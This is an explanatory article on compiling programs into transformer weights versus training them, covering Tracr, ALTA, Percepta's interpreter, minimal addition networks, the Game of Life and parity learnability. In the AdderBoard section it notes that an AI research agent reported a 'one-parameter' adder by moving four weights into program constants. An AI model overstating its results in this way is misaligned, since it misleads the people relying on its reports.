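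The frac_prevs network could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy, but it performed worse with fewer than 6. In a version with 8 dimensions, the features that matter most for the task (the input "x", is_x and frac_prevs) mostly had their own dimensions. The matrix discarded the dimensions for the other letters, which the program never uses. The positions were in superposition, as one would expect, since a token has only one position. The features for "x" and is_x also partly overlapped, probably because they carry nearly the same information.

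After compression, the sorting network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original (1 would mean that they point in the same direction). Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to how the networks encoded each number's target position. The original network used a one-hot vector, while the compressed one seemed to use a single number. Gradient descent had changed the encoding even though it could adjust only one matrix and the loss penalised the change. High accuracy therefore did not show that the compressed network still ran the program in its original form.

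### What ALTA adds

The language and compiler in Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), *ALTA*, remove two of Tracr's main limits.

The first is the lack of loops. ALTA compiles programs into transformers whose layers all share the same weights, so each layer can run one pass of the same loop. In a design called the Universal Transformer, the number of layers can also depend on the input, and computation stops when a variable specified in the program reaches a given value. One ALTA program adds two whole numbers of any size, using N + 2 layers when the larger has N digits. Shaw and colleagues tested the compiled network on numbers of 1 to 50 digits, and it got every sum right. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that used a digit-by-digit method like this one would run out of layers on long enough numbers.

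The second limit is the size of the lookup tables. A table for several variables needs an entry for every combination of their values, whereas ALTA stores a list of if–then rules. Each rule includes only the variables it depends on, and a variable keeps its old value if no rule applies. For example, checking whether a five-letter string is one of 10,000 known words takes 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) hidden units with a full table, but only 10,000 rules, one for each word.

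This saving makes much larger programs practical. SCAN is a test in which a system translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The ALTA program for SCAN builds a tree of the command's grammatical structure, then goes through the tree to produce the actions. The program's variables can take more than 10⁶⁰ combinations of values, yet the compiled network needs fewer than 2,000 hidden units in its feed-forward layers. It solves every SCAN example, although the longest ones require up to 512 layers.

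ALTA has limited support for arithmetic on real numbers, and it can't express outputs that are probabilities, which language models produce. Shaw and colleagues note that the compiler can reach only a relatively small part of the parameter space. They also used ALTA to study why training often fails to find programs that a transformer can represent.

### Transformers that run programs from their input

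Tracr and ALTA build each program into the weights. In their 2025 proof, Shaw and colleagues instead built an interpreter into the weights and supplied the program as input, so one network can run many programs.

Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) constructed a transformer by hand in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*. Its input contains a list of commands, a memory and a scratchpad for intermediate results. The output of each pass becomes the input to the next, just as a processor updates its memory one instruction at a time.

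Their simplest machine has a single instruction, SUBLEQ(a, b, c). It subtracts the number in memory cell a from the number in cell b, stores the result in b, and jumps to command c if the result is zero or less. This instruction alone is enough for general computation, given enough memory. For example, a program can add a to b using a cell z that contains 0. It subtracts a from z, which leaves −a in z, and then subtracts z from b, which leaves b + a in b.

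To run one instruction, the network uses attention to find that instruction and copy the two numbers it refers to into the scratchpad. Feed-forward layers do the subtraction, attention writes the result back to memory, and further layers work out which instruction comes next. This takes nine layers, however long the program is. Giannou and colleagues built 13-layer networks that approximately invert matrices or train a small neural network by gradient descent.

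In *Loom*, Turkcan (2026) fitted 22 instructions into eight layers and wrote a compiler for a subset of C. All 22 instructions share one layer that performs subtraction. The layer relies on the fact that, for any integer t, ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t) is 1 if t is zero or more and 0 if t is negative. Two ReLU units can therefore test exactly whether t is negative, and six are enough to compute each bit of the result. Turkcan checked the method on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

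Softmax attention always leaves small errors, which would build up over thousands of passes. Loom's last layer removes them by rounding the stored bits back to exactly +1 or −1. The default version has 4.7 million parameters, and a smaller version runs a 284-instruction Sudoku solver.

### Were Percepta's weights compiled or trained?

In the March 2026 post *Can LLMs Be Computers?*, Tzamos and colleagues at the AI company Percepta described a transformer that executes C programs (Tzamos, 2026). A standard tool first translates the C code into WebAssembly, a set of simple instructions for a virtual machine. The transformer receives these instructions as tokens and runs them, writing out each step as more tokens. It has seven layers, a residual stream of 36 dimensions and 18 attention heads per layer, each of size 2. It produces more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor, and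 it solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes.

As in the proof by Pérez and colleagues, the list of past outputs serves as the memory, and attention selects the highest-scoring position instead of averaging by softmax. To read address i, a head has to find the earlier step that stored something there. Two dimensions are enough for this. Suppose the key for address j is (2j, −j²) and the query for address i is (i, 1). Their dot product is

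2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

which is largest when j = i. Because the keys are points in a plane, a geometric search can find the highest-scoring one without checking them all. The search time grows with the logarithm of the number of past tokens, so a million tokens require on the order of 20 steps.

Percepta compiled these weights rather than training them, although secondary accounts disagree on this. The austegard.com blog post *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* describes an interpreter compiled directly into the weight matrices, while other readers took the network to be a trained one. Percepta's own wording is confusing, because one sentence refers to an interpreter that "the model learns". But the next sentence mentions "the compilation machinery we built for generating those weights", and Percepta's GitHub page describes the project's software as a way to "compile programs directly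 into transformer weights". Tzamos also guarantees that the transformer runs the Sudoku solver correctly on every puzzle if the solver is correct. Good results on test puzzles couldn't establish that guarantee, but it follows from a correct construction.

Percepta's result is therefore evidence about what a small transformer can represent, and not about what training would find.

### Compiling into an existing language model

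Others have since added compiled parts to trained language models. *LM2* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) describes a project called Qwenputer, which compiled a processor into extra layers of Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight language model. A later version, QwenPU, runs a tiny story-writing network as a program on that processor. It is very slow because the large model must process about 25,000 tokens for each character of the story.

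Chawla and Dhiman avoided the processor by compiling a story-writing network directly into the larger model, so each character takes only one token. The main difficulty was precision, because the larger model's number format represents every whole number from −256 to 256 exactly, but not every whole number beyond that range. They therefore trained the small network so that its hidden units output only 0 or 1 and most of its weights are −1, 0 or 1. The compiler makes each yes-or-no decision with the same pair of ReLU units that Loom uses.

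In the tested runs, the compiled network produced exactly the same characters as the original. But it predicts text less well than the network that QwenPU runs, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894 (lower is better). In this case, gradient descent found the small network's weights, and the compiler only translated them.

### How compiled weights differ from trained ones

Lindner and colleagues describe the weights of Tracr's networks as ones that training could "in principle" reach. These weights belong to the same parameter space as those that training usually produces, but look very different from them.

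Attention in a compiled network is almost all-or-nothing. The selectors are tables of true and false values, and the compiler makes the attention scores large enough for softmax to reproduce those tables closely. Trained heads can spread their attention in any proportions.

Compiled variables are mostly one-hot and have their own dimensions. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that Tracr's networks have no features in superposition and that most of their weights and activations (the values computed inside the network) are zero.

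Tracr and ALTA also leave out layer normalisation. It rescales the whole vector at each position, so the number a layer reads for one variable would depend on all the others. Leaving it out simplifies compilation but isn't necessary, as the circuits compiled into Qwen models show.

Compiled networks can have idle parts. In the frac_prevs network, half the layers and most of the weights do nothing. But we know what each part of a compiled network does, if anything. In a trained network, most weights are nonzero and researchers have to work out what they do.

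### Training networks to implement a known program

These differences matter to people who build interpretability tools, which are used to work out how a trained network does its task. A compiled network is a good test for such a tool because the right answer is known. But a tool that succeeds on a network full of zeros might still fail on an ordinary one. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained networks to implement known programs, with weights that look more natural. Their collection, InterpBench, contains 85 transformers that implement programs compiled with Tracr and one that implements a simplified version of a mechanism researchers had found in the language model GPT-2.

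The training method assigns each step of the program to a component of the new network, such as an attention head or a feed-forward layer. It then checks the components by swapping activations between inputs. In frac_prevs, for example, one component might be assigned to compute is_x. The researchers run the network on x, a, c, x, x, but replace that component's activations with the ones it produces on a, a, a, a, a. If the component computes is_x, and the rest of the network uses it as the program does, the output should be 0 at every position, and the loss penalises any other result.

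This check alone can miss a component that has no assigned role but does part of the work. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the activations of those components and penalised any change in the output. A third term in the loss rewards correct answers when nothing has been swapped. They trained the 16 main networks until all of them passed both kinds of swap test on all the validation data.

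For frac_prevs, the resulting weights were distributed much more like those of an ordinarily trained network than like Tracr's. The researchers also tested the networks with ACDC, a tool that searches for the components responsible for a behaviour. They removed the components that ACDC had marked as unimportant and measured how accuracy changed. On 11 randomly chosen tasks, the results for the InterpBench networks correlated more strongly with those for ordinarily trained networks than the results for Tracr's networks did. The InterpBench networks are still not fully realistic, because each performs only one task and so has too few features to show superposition.

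InterpBench shows that gradient descent can train a transformer to implement a known program with less tidy weights than a compiler would produce. But the training loss also specified which intermediate values the network should compute and where, which is far more information than examples of correct answers provide. So the result doesn't show that gradient descent would find the same program from inputs and outputs alone.

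## How do trained networks compare with hand-written ones on the same task?

InterpBench trained its networks with the help of a loss that specified their intermediate values. For a few small tasks, people have both written weights by hand and trained networks on only inputs and correct outputs, so we can compare the network sizes that the two methods need. People have put the most effort into addition.

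### The AdderBoard challenge

In early 2026, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to each train the smallest possible transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644. Papailiopoulos then opened the problem to everyone as a contest called AdderBoard, with separate tables for trained and hand-coded networks.

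An entry must use self-attention and write its answer one digit at a time. The program that runs it must be general enough to run a transformer for some other task. The test consists of 10,000 random pairs of numbers and ten difficult pairs. Trained entries may use any training algorithm that isn't specific to addition, but entrants can still design the architecture, number format and training examples specifically for addition.

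| Number of parameters | Hand-coded | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| First trained entries | – | 6,080 and 1,644 |
| AdderBoard in April 2026 | 10 | 62 |
| Smaller networks not in that table | 5 | 57 |

The 57-parameter network is MicroAdder, from March 2026. The 5-parameter network is from October (Ganesan 2026, *Infinity Machine*). An AI research agent designed it in eight minutes for about a dollar, and it got all 10,010 test sums right.

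### How a hand-coded adder works

Many hand-coded entries add column by column, as people do on paper. If the numbers are written with the units digit first, the network has to find the two digits in the current column, compute whether the previous column produced a carry, and turn the result into an output digit.

Each number takes up eleven positions, ten for its digits and one for the symbol after it, so digits in the same place in the two numbers are always eleven positions apart. If the position code is a point that goes round a circle once every eleven positions, those two digits have the same code. An attention head that selects that code attends to both digits equally, and its output is half their sum.

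The carry can be worked out from what the network has already written. Suppose the previous column contained digits a and b, and the network wrote z there. Then a + b − z is 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry, and 0 or −1 if it didn't. Two ReLU units can tell these cases apart:

carry = ReLU(a + b − z − 8) − ReLU(a + b − z − 9)

To add 47 and 85, for example, the network first writes 2, the last digit of 7 + 5 = 12. For the next column, it computes 7 + 5 − 2 = 10, which indicates a carry, so it adds 4 + 8 + 1 = 13 and writes 3. Then 4 + 8 − 3 = 9 indicates another carry, so it writes 1. The digits in reverse order give the answer, 132.

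Two more ReLU units can subtract 10 from a column's total when it is 10 or more. To choose the output digit, the network gives each candidate d a score of 2zd − d², where z is now the digit it has computed. The exact match, d = z, scores highest, as it does for the memory addresses in Percepta's transformer.

The blog post *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains a 36-parameter design that writes the most significant digit first and treats the whole sum as one number, with no separate step for carries. In the first layer, attention to a marker (such as the plus sign) becomes ten times weaker with each position after it, which gives every digit its power of ten. The second layer averages the digits multiplied by their powers of ten. Digits already written count as negative, so the average is proportional to the amount still to be written.

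In the example, that amount starts at 132. The network compares it with 50, 150, 250 and so on, the midpoints of the ranges for first digits 0, 1, 2 and so on. The closest is 150, so it writes 1 and has 32 left. Among 5, 15, 25 and 35, the closest to 32 is 35, so it writes 3. The last digit needs a correction because the remaining 2 is equally far from 1.5 and 2.5.

Storing an 11-digit sum in a single number requires double precision (64 bits), since the usual 32-bit format keeps only about seven decimal digits. The designer doubts that a transformer could learn this method, because its very large output scores would probably make training unstable and almost nobody trains in double precision.

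### MicroAdder

In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev (2026) trained a 57-parameter transformer that got all 10,010 test sums right. It has one layer, one attention head, two hidden units and a residual stream of five dimensions. All 57 parameters started at random values. Training took 60,000 steps, or about five minutes on one graphics processor.

In a typical training run, the network gets 50–70% of individual digits right during the first 20,000 steps but almost no complete sums. Then, within a few thousand steps, the share of correct sums jumps to above 90%. Zarechnev attributes the jump to the network learning to carry, and calls it grokking, a term for a sudden change from memorising to generalising. Accuracy on whole sums then swings between 50% and 100% before it settles. In the 57-parameter run, the jump came at step 44,000.

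Long carries are hard to learn from random sums because they are rare. In 9999999999 + 1, a carry from the units column travels through all the others. For this to happen, the units must add up to at least 10 (a 45% chance) and each of the other nine columns must add up to exactly 9 (a 10% chance). That is about one random sum in 2.2 billion.

Zarechnev therefore added examples with many carries. At first these made up 30% of the training data, and the program removed them whenever the network got more than 90% of digits right. Accuracy then fell, the program put the examples back, and the cycle repeated. Only about 1 in 10 random starts of a 75-parameter version succeeded. Zarechnev then raised the starting share to 80% and reduced it on a fixed schedule, regardless of accuracy. A 74-parameter version then succeeded from all three random starts.

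If the true success rate were still 10%, three successes out of three would happen only once in a thousand tries, so the improvement is probably real. But Zarechnev's claim of success from 100% of random starts is too strong for three runs, because a true rate of 37% would produce the same result one time in twenty. Zarechnev also changed the share and the schedule together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. For the 57-parameter version, the write-up lists one successful start.

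### What the gap measures

Zarechnev calls the difference between hand-coded and trained sizes the "discoverability gap" and attributes it to not knowing the solution in advance. The write-up gives a ratio of 1.43, comparing a 57-parameter trained network with a 40-parameter hand-coded one. The ratio is 5.7 with the 10-parameter network as the baseline and 11.4 with Ganesan's. It rises because designers found smaller hand-coded networks, not because training changed.

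The numbers also depend on what counts as a parameter. AdderBoard counts a weight once even if the network uses it in several places. MicroAdder uses one matrix of 10 weights in three places, which would count as 30 parameters if each place had its own copy. AdderBoard also doesn't count position codes produced by a fixed formula. A rival contest, described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition*, also counts frozen parameters and most stored constants. Storing MicroAdder's ten frozen position numbers as parameters would raise its total to 67.

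The choice of counting rule matters even more for hand-coded networks. The 36-parameter design has 95 nonzero weights, and the count of 36 leaves out matrices that only copy their input. The same code collection, *TinyAdder*, includes a 9-parameter version that reuses a few numbers and generates others by formula, which its designer admits stretches the rules. Ganesan's agent went further in a later session, reporting a one-parameter network after 2.5 minutes. It had turned four of the five weights into constants in the program, so a strict count still gave five parameters.

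People also supplied much of the structure of the smallest trained networks. MicroAdder started as a 242-parameter design by another contestant, and Zarechnev, working with Claude, shrank it in twelve steps, several of which came from inspecting trained networks. One version placed the ten digits on an ellipse, and training made the ellipse's two axes almost equal, with a ratio of 1.005. Zarechnev then fixed the shape as a circle, which takes one parameter fewer. The circle needs three parameters, compared with 20 for a free table of two numbers per digit. Gradient descent set the final 57 values, but earlier training runs and human decisions had already narrowed the parameter space around a solution.

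Both records are only upper limits on how many parameters are needed. An early note on AdderBoard describes a sharp drop in accuracy below about 800 parameters, which several researchers had seen. Better architectures and training later brought the trained record down to less than a tenth of that, so today's smallest trained network may not be the smallest that training can find.

In *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, Liu suggests some reasons why training needs more parameters than a hand-written design. Liu sketched a network that used a short convolution (a fixed pattern of weights that slides along the sequence) instead of attention. About ten parameters should be enough for it to reach 99.5% accuracy. The network Liu successfully trained had 181. The design needs weights in the ratio 1:10:100, which are hard to learn, and some ReLU units can end up "dead",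 outputting zero on every input. A dead unit has zero gradient, so training can't revive it, and the network needs spare units to replace it.

Hand-written weights can also complement trained ones. In *Weight-Space Micromachines* (Papailiopoulos, 2026), AI agents wrote small modules, such as a calculator and a mistake detector, directly as weights and attached them to a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base. Without further training, the modules raised the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, from 41% to 55%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 54%, and the combination reached 60%. On a test of following instructions, the modules alone scored 35%, compared with 46% for reinforcement learning. One module lets the model retry a problem and take a vote, so part of the gain may come from extra computation.

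### The Game of Life

AdderBoard compares hand-coded and trained networks that have different architectures. Springer and Kenyon (2020) ran a more controlled comparison in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*. They wrote working weights for a small network by hand, then trained the same architecture.

The Game of Life is played on a grid of live and dead cells. A cell is alive at the next step if it has exactly three live neighbours, or if it is alive now and has exactly two. Let c be 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, and let n be its number of live neighbours. The hand-written network computes

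h = ReLU( ReLU(n + c − 2) − 10 ReLU(n + c/10 − 3) )

| Cell now | Live neighbours | ReLU(n + c − 2) | ReLU(n + c/10 − 3) | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dead | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| dead | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| live | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| live | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| live | 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| live | 4 | 3 | 1.1 | 0 |

The network applies the same 25 parameters at every cell. Each of its two inner ReLUs has nine weights and a bias, combining their outputs takes three more parameters, and a final unit that pushes the result towards 0 or 1 has another two.

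Springer and Kenyon trained 64 copies of this network, each from different random starting weights and on a million random boards. Three of the 64 (4.7%) learned the rule perfectly. With three times as many units in each hidden layer, more than half did.

Predicting several steps ahead was much harder to learn. Stacked copies of the hand-written network can predict n steps with 23n + 2 parameters, but no trained network of the minimal size learned to predict even two steps. Networks had to be four times as wide to learn two steps more than half the time, and even 24 times the width was not enough for three to five steps.

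Changing a single weight could make training fail. Springer and Kenyon took starting weights that had led to a solution, flipped the sign of one at random, and trained again. About 20% of these runs failed. When they flipped the sign of one weight in a network that had already solved the task, about 90% of the runs failed to get back to a solution.

As with MicroAdder, the choice of training examples mattered. Of the minimal networks trained on boards with 35% of cells alive, 14% succeeded, about twice the rate at 40% and three times the rate at 30%. Springer and Kenyon suspect that the best training boards are those that leave the most cells alive at the next step, because they contain many of the neighbour counts the rule depends on.

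In *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, Ahmed and Davis (2026) kept the 25 parameters and changed the activation function instead, running 16 trials with each of several functions. ReLU never succeeded, which is consistent with the earlier 4.7% success rate, since at that rate all 16 trials would fail almost half the time. Squaring the input succeeded in 94% of trials, and so did SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs.

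Squaring suits this task because the output has to rise and then fall as the number of live neighbours grows, as a parabola does. Let s = n + c/2, where n is the number of live neighbours and c is 1 if the cell is alive now and 0 if it is dead. The cell will be alive at the next step exactly when s is 2.5, 3 or 3.5, so (s − 3)² is at most 0.25 for cells that will be alive and at least 1 for all others. One squaring unit can therefore separate the two cases, whereas ReLU units have to build the rise and the fall separately. Leshno and colleagues proved that networks with a polynomial activation function can't approximate every continuous function, but that is no disadvantage here because a polynomial fits this task well.

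These results show that the ReLU networks didn't fail simply because they had too few parameters. Making them wider can fix the problem, and so can a more suitable activation function. Choosing that function requires some knowledge of the rule, much as the smallest adders relied on their designers' knowledge of addition.

### A language of repeated symbols

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, found a failure in a much larger network on an even simpler task. In their artificial language, SpamLang, every sequence is one randomly chosen symbol repeated, so after the first symbol a model only has to keep copying it.

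It is easy to write down weights that let a language model predict any of its symbols. The last layer stores one vector for each symbol and scores the symbol by the dot product of that vector with the network's final vector. Even in two dimensions, the stored vectors can be different points on a circle of radius 1. To predict a symbol, the network makes its final vector a large multiple of that symbol's stored vector. The symbol then gets the highest score, and its probability approaches 1 as the multiple grows. With 131,072 symbols on one circle, the multiple would have to be in the billions. With hundreds of dimensions, the stored vectors can be much further apart, so the multiple can be much smaller.

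Godey and Artzi trained a transformer with 106 million parameters (not counting the symbols' vectors) and 576 dimensions. They varied the number of symbols from 1,024 to 131,072, training on about 41 million tokens each time. With few symbols, the network learned to copy at most of the learning rates (step sizes) they tried. As the number of symbols grew, the network became more sensitive to the learning rate, and with the most symbols, none of the rates worked properly. When generating text, the network with 16,384 symbols repeated its first symbol correctly, while the one with 131,072 produced mostly wrong symbols.

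Godey and Artzi's explanation is that the last layer is a bottleneck for the gradient. The error in a prediction has 131,072 components, one for each symbol's score. The earlier layers receive only 576 numbers, because the rest of the error corresponds to changes in the scores that no change in the final vector could produce. In trained language models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3, they found that this step removes 95–99% of the gradient's size.

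The experiment doesn't fully isolate this cause, because larger vocabularies also leave fewer examples of each symbol. Godey and Artzi note that each symbol still occurs about 300 times with the largest vocabulary. But each of the 640,000 training sequences repeats a single symbol, so those occurrences come from only about five sequences per symbol, compared with 625 for the smallest vocabulary. This shortage could partly explain the failure, but the network still didn't learn a function that it could represent.

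### Why spare parameters help the search

A common explanation for the Game of Life results comes from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018), which proposes that a large network contains small subnetworks whose starting weights happen to let them learn the task alone. The pruned two-unit networks in the paper's XOR experiment are an example. On this view, a wider network is more likely to contain such a subnetwork.

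A rough calculation shows that this could account for the Game of Life figures. If one minimal network succeeds 4.7% of the time, 15 independent attempts have about a 51% chance of at least one success. A minimal network needs two units in its first hidden layer and one in its second. The network with three times the width has six and three, which gives 15 possible pairs in the first layer and three choices in the second, so it contains 45 minimal networks. They share weights and train together, so they aren't independent attempts, but 45 overlapping ones could plausibly give the success rate of over 50% that Springer and Kenyon found.

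In theory, deleting some connections from a large enough random network is enough to approximate a target network, without adjusting the remaining weights. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) shows that the random network needs to be surprisingly little larger than the target. The subsets of k random weights have 2ᵏ possible sums, so a few weights are enough for one of those sums to come close to any desired weight. Spare parameters therefore guarantee that a good subnetwork exists, but finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case, and training may not find it.

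Gradient descent also changes all the weights together, so it doesn't have to pick one subnetwork and leave the rest alone. Spare units give it ways around obstacles such as Liu's dead units, but they only help when the problem is the lack of a good starting point. The SpamLang network had millions of spare parameters, but they couldn't widen its output layer or supply more examples of each symbol.

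## Why is parity easy to write down and hard to train?

The parity of a string of bits is whether it has an odd or even number of ones. The string 10110 has three ones, so its parity is odd, and flipping any one of its bits makes the parity even. XOR is the parity of two bits.

A RASP program can compute parity with one aggregate operation, which finds the fraction of ones, and one elementwise function, which turns that fraction into a count and tests whether the count is odd. But a compiler like Tracr would implement that test as a table with an entry for each possible count, so longer strings would need a larger network. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) gives a single set of transformer weights that computes parity for strings of any length.

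### The hand-written transformer

The network has two layers, two attention heads per layer and a residual stream of nine dimensions. Its input has n positions, numbered from 0. Position 0 contains a special token, and the other positions contain the bits. The vector at position i includes the number i/n and another number that is +1 if i is even and −1 if i is odd. If the string contains k ones, the network works as follows:

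1. **Count the ones.** A head in the first layer attends equally to all positions. Because attention averages, it gives k/n instead of k. It also averages a marker on the special token, which gives 1/n.
2. **Mark position k.** The feed-forward layer at each position i computes ReLU(k − i − 1) − 2 ReLU(k − i) + ReLU(k − i + 1), with everything divided by n. The result is 1/n at position k and 0 everywhere else.
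3. **Test whether position k is odd.** In the second layer, one head attends more strongly to odd positions and the other to even positions. Both heads average the marks from step 2, and the network subtracts the second average from the first. The difference, s, is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

For 10110, n is 6 and k is 3, so the mark is at position 3. If the first head's attention scores are +1 for odd positions and −1 for even ones, it gives each odd position a weight of 0.294 and each even position 0.040. The second head does the reverse. The difference is s = (0.294 − 0.040)/6 = 0.042, which is positive, so the network correctly outputs "odd". Chiang and Cholak tested the construction on strings of up to 1,000 bits, and its output was always correct.

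### Keeping the answer from fading

The network converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), that the string is odd. For 10110 this is 0.511. With 999 bits, s is about ±0.0000015, and the probability for an odd string is 0.5000004. The network still classifies the string correctly, but the loss is almost as high as for random guessing.

Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that in any transformer whose components cannot amplify small differences without limit, changing one symbol in a string of length n changes the output by at most a constant divided by n. Flipping one bit changes the parity, so the outputs for odd and even strings must move closer together as the strings get longer.

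Chiang and Cholak got around this limit with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by √(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant. They stored every number together with its negative, so the mean is always zero. An extra layer then removes everything except s and −s. If ε = 0, normalising the pair (0.0000015, −0.0000015) gives (1, −1), and the answer no longer depends on the length of the string.

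Real implementations use a positive ε to avoid dividing by zero. With ε = 0.00001, the same pair becomes about (0.0005, −0.0005), so the answer still fades. Kövér and colleagues proved that if ε is positive, any given transformer of the kind they studied eventually fails to keep its two answers a fixed distance apart, for parity and every other function that isn't constant.

*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives a newer construction in which the differences between attention scores grow with the length of the string. Its outputs for odd-parity and even-parity strings stay a fixed distance apart.

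### One weight off by 0.2%

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train transformers on parity. They used the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings as in the construction, but wider vectors. Training failed with these settings and with many others.

To see why gradient descent would have trouble finding their solution, they varied the weight that produces k/n, whose correct value is 1. The loss rose and fell rapidly as the weight moved away from 1. For example, if a string contains 500 ones and the weight is 1.002, the first layer counts 501 ones, the network marks an odd position, and the answer is wrong. At 1.004 it counts 502 and the answer is right again. The slope of the loss near the solution therefore gives very little information about where the correct weight is, and longer strings require a more precise weight.

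This applies to one solution, and training could in principle have found another. Theorists have looked for obstacles that don't depend on a particular set of weights.

### When the relevant bits are unknown

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) studied a version in which the label is the parity of a hidden subset S of the n bits. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets. The label χ_S(x) is +1 if the bits in S contain an even number of ones, and −1 if they contain an odd number.

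Labels from two different subsets S and T are uncorrelated. In the product χ_S(x)χ_T(x), the bits in both subsets cancel, which leaves the parity of the bits in exactly one of them. That parity is +1 for half of all strings and −1 for the other half, so the product averages to zero.

Now consider a network g trained with the loss ½(g(x) − χ_S(x))². The gradient for a weight θᵢ is the average over x of

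(g(x) − χ_S(x)) · ∂g/∂θᵢ.

Only the part containing χ_S depends on the hidden subset. It is the correlation between the label and a fixed function of x, namely ∂g/∂θᵢ. Since the 2ⁿ parities are uncorrelated, the squares of this function's correlations with all of them can add up to no more than the function's own mean square. On average, then, each squared correlation is at most that mean square divided by 2ⁿ. Adding up over all the weights gives

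variance of the gradient across subsets ≤ G²/2ⁿ,

where G² is the average over x of the sum of the squares of all the ∂g/∂θᵢ.

For n = 30, the gradient for one hidden subset typically differs from the average gradient by at most G/2¹⁵, or about 0.00003G. Estimating the gradient from B examples gives a sampling error of roughly G/√B. Reducing that error to G/2¹⁵ would take about 2³⁰ (1.07 billion) examples per step, as many as there are 30-bit strings.

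The experiments fit this estimate. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, more than enough to represent any of these parities. Training got harder as n grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing. The argument applies to any differentiable network, so changing the architecture wouldn't remove the problem.

The examples contain enough information to identify S. Each one gives a linear equation, modulo 2, about which bits are in S. With slightly more than n examples, a computer can usually solve the equations by Gaussian elimination in about n³ steps. Averaging the gradient over many examples hides this information. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) extends the hardness result to gradients that are averaged over a finite sample and contain tiny errors. But as *Poly-time universality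 and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out, the 2017 argument doesn't prove that stochastic gradient descent must fail, because gradients from individual examples can reveal the subset.

The ability to represent many functions can guarantee that some of them are hard to learn. According to *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026), ReLU networks wide enough to represent every parity always have some target that gradient descent can't learn in polynomially many steps. Most other targets may still be easy to learn, and the result doesn't cover stochastic methods.

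If only a few bits matter, there are far fewer subsets to tell apart. There are 4,060 ways to choose 3 bits out of 30, and the typical difference between gradients can be as large as G/64. Transformers can learn some of these parities. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021) reports successes only on strings of 50 bits or fewer. In *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024), repeated passes over the same data helped a transformer learn the parity of 6 bits out of 20. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a transformer found the right 9 bits out of 20 after a curriculum that began with written intermediate steps and gradually removed them.

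### Why parity of all the bits is hard for transformers

The gradient argument doesn't explain Chiang and Cholak's failed training runs. Those runs used the parity of all the bits, so there was only one possible target and no hidden subset to find. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can solve this version. Such a network only has to remember whether the number of ones so far is odd.

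*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) gives an explanation specific to transformers, based on sensitivity. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the mean over all strings of length n. Parity has the highest possible average sensitivity, n. The average sensitivity of majority, which is 1 if more than half the bits are ones, grows only as √n, because one flip can change the output only when the numbers of ones and zeros are almost equal.

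| Function of 100 bits | Average sensitivity | Strings on which no single flip matters | Did trained transformers learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | none | no |
| Majority | 8.0 | 84% | yes, perfectly |
| First bit | 1 | none | yes, perfectly |

The last column comes from Kövér and colleagues, who trained transformers of many sizes on 10,000 strings per function.

Attention dilutes the effect of one bit in a string of length n to about 1/n, so a transformer that computes parity has to amplify that effect. It can do this with large weights, or with layer normalisation, which amplifies a vector when the standard deviation of its entries is tiny. Hahn and Rofin proved that the combined amplification must grow at least as fast as the average sensitivity divided by √(n log n). As strings get longer, this lower bound increases without limit for parity but shrinks for majority.

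A small change in the weights can greatly reduce the amplification that layer normalisation provides. If a vector's entries have a standard deviation of 0.01, layer normalisation divides by 0.01, which amplifies the differences between entries 100 times. If a small weight change adds random errors of about 0.05 to the entries, the standard deviation rises to about 0.051 and the amplification drops to about 20 times.

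Hahn and Rofin turned this into a theorem about the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the weights. They measured sharpness by moving all the weights a small distance ρ in a random direction and averaging the squared change in the output. For a sufficiently wide transformer with outputs of +1 and −1, the sharpness on very long strings is at least the average sensitivity divided by n, minus a small term that shrinks as the network gets wider. The bound still holds as ρ approaches zero.

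For parity, the lower bound is close to 1, which is the mean squared error of a network that always outputs 0. Any change in the weights, however small, ruins the network's answers on long enough strings. Solutions for parity are therefore isolated points at the bottom of very steep holes in the loss surface, and random starting weights are very unlikely to be near one. For majority, the average sensitivity divided by n tends to zero, so the theorem doesn't imply that solutions are sharp.

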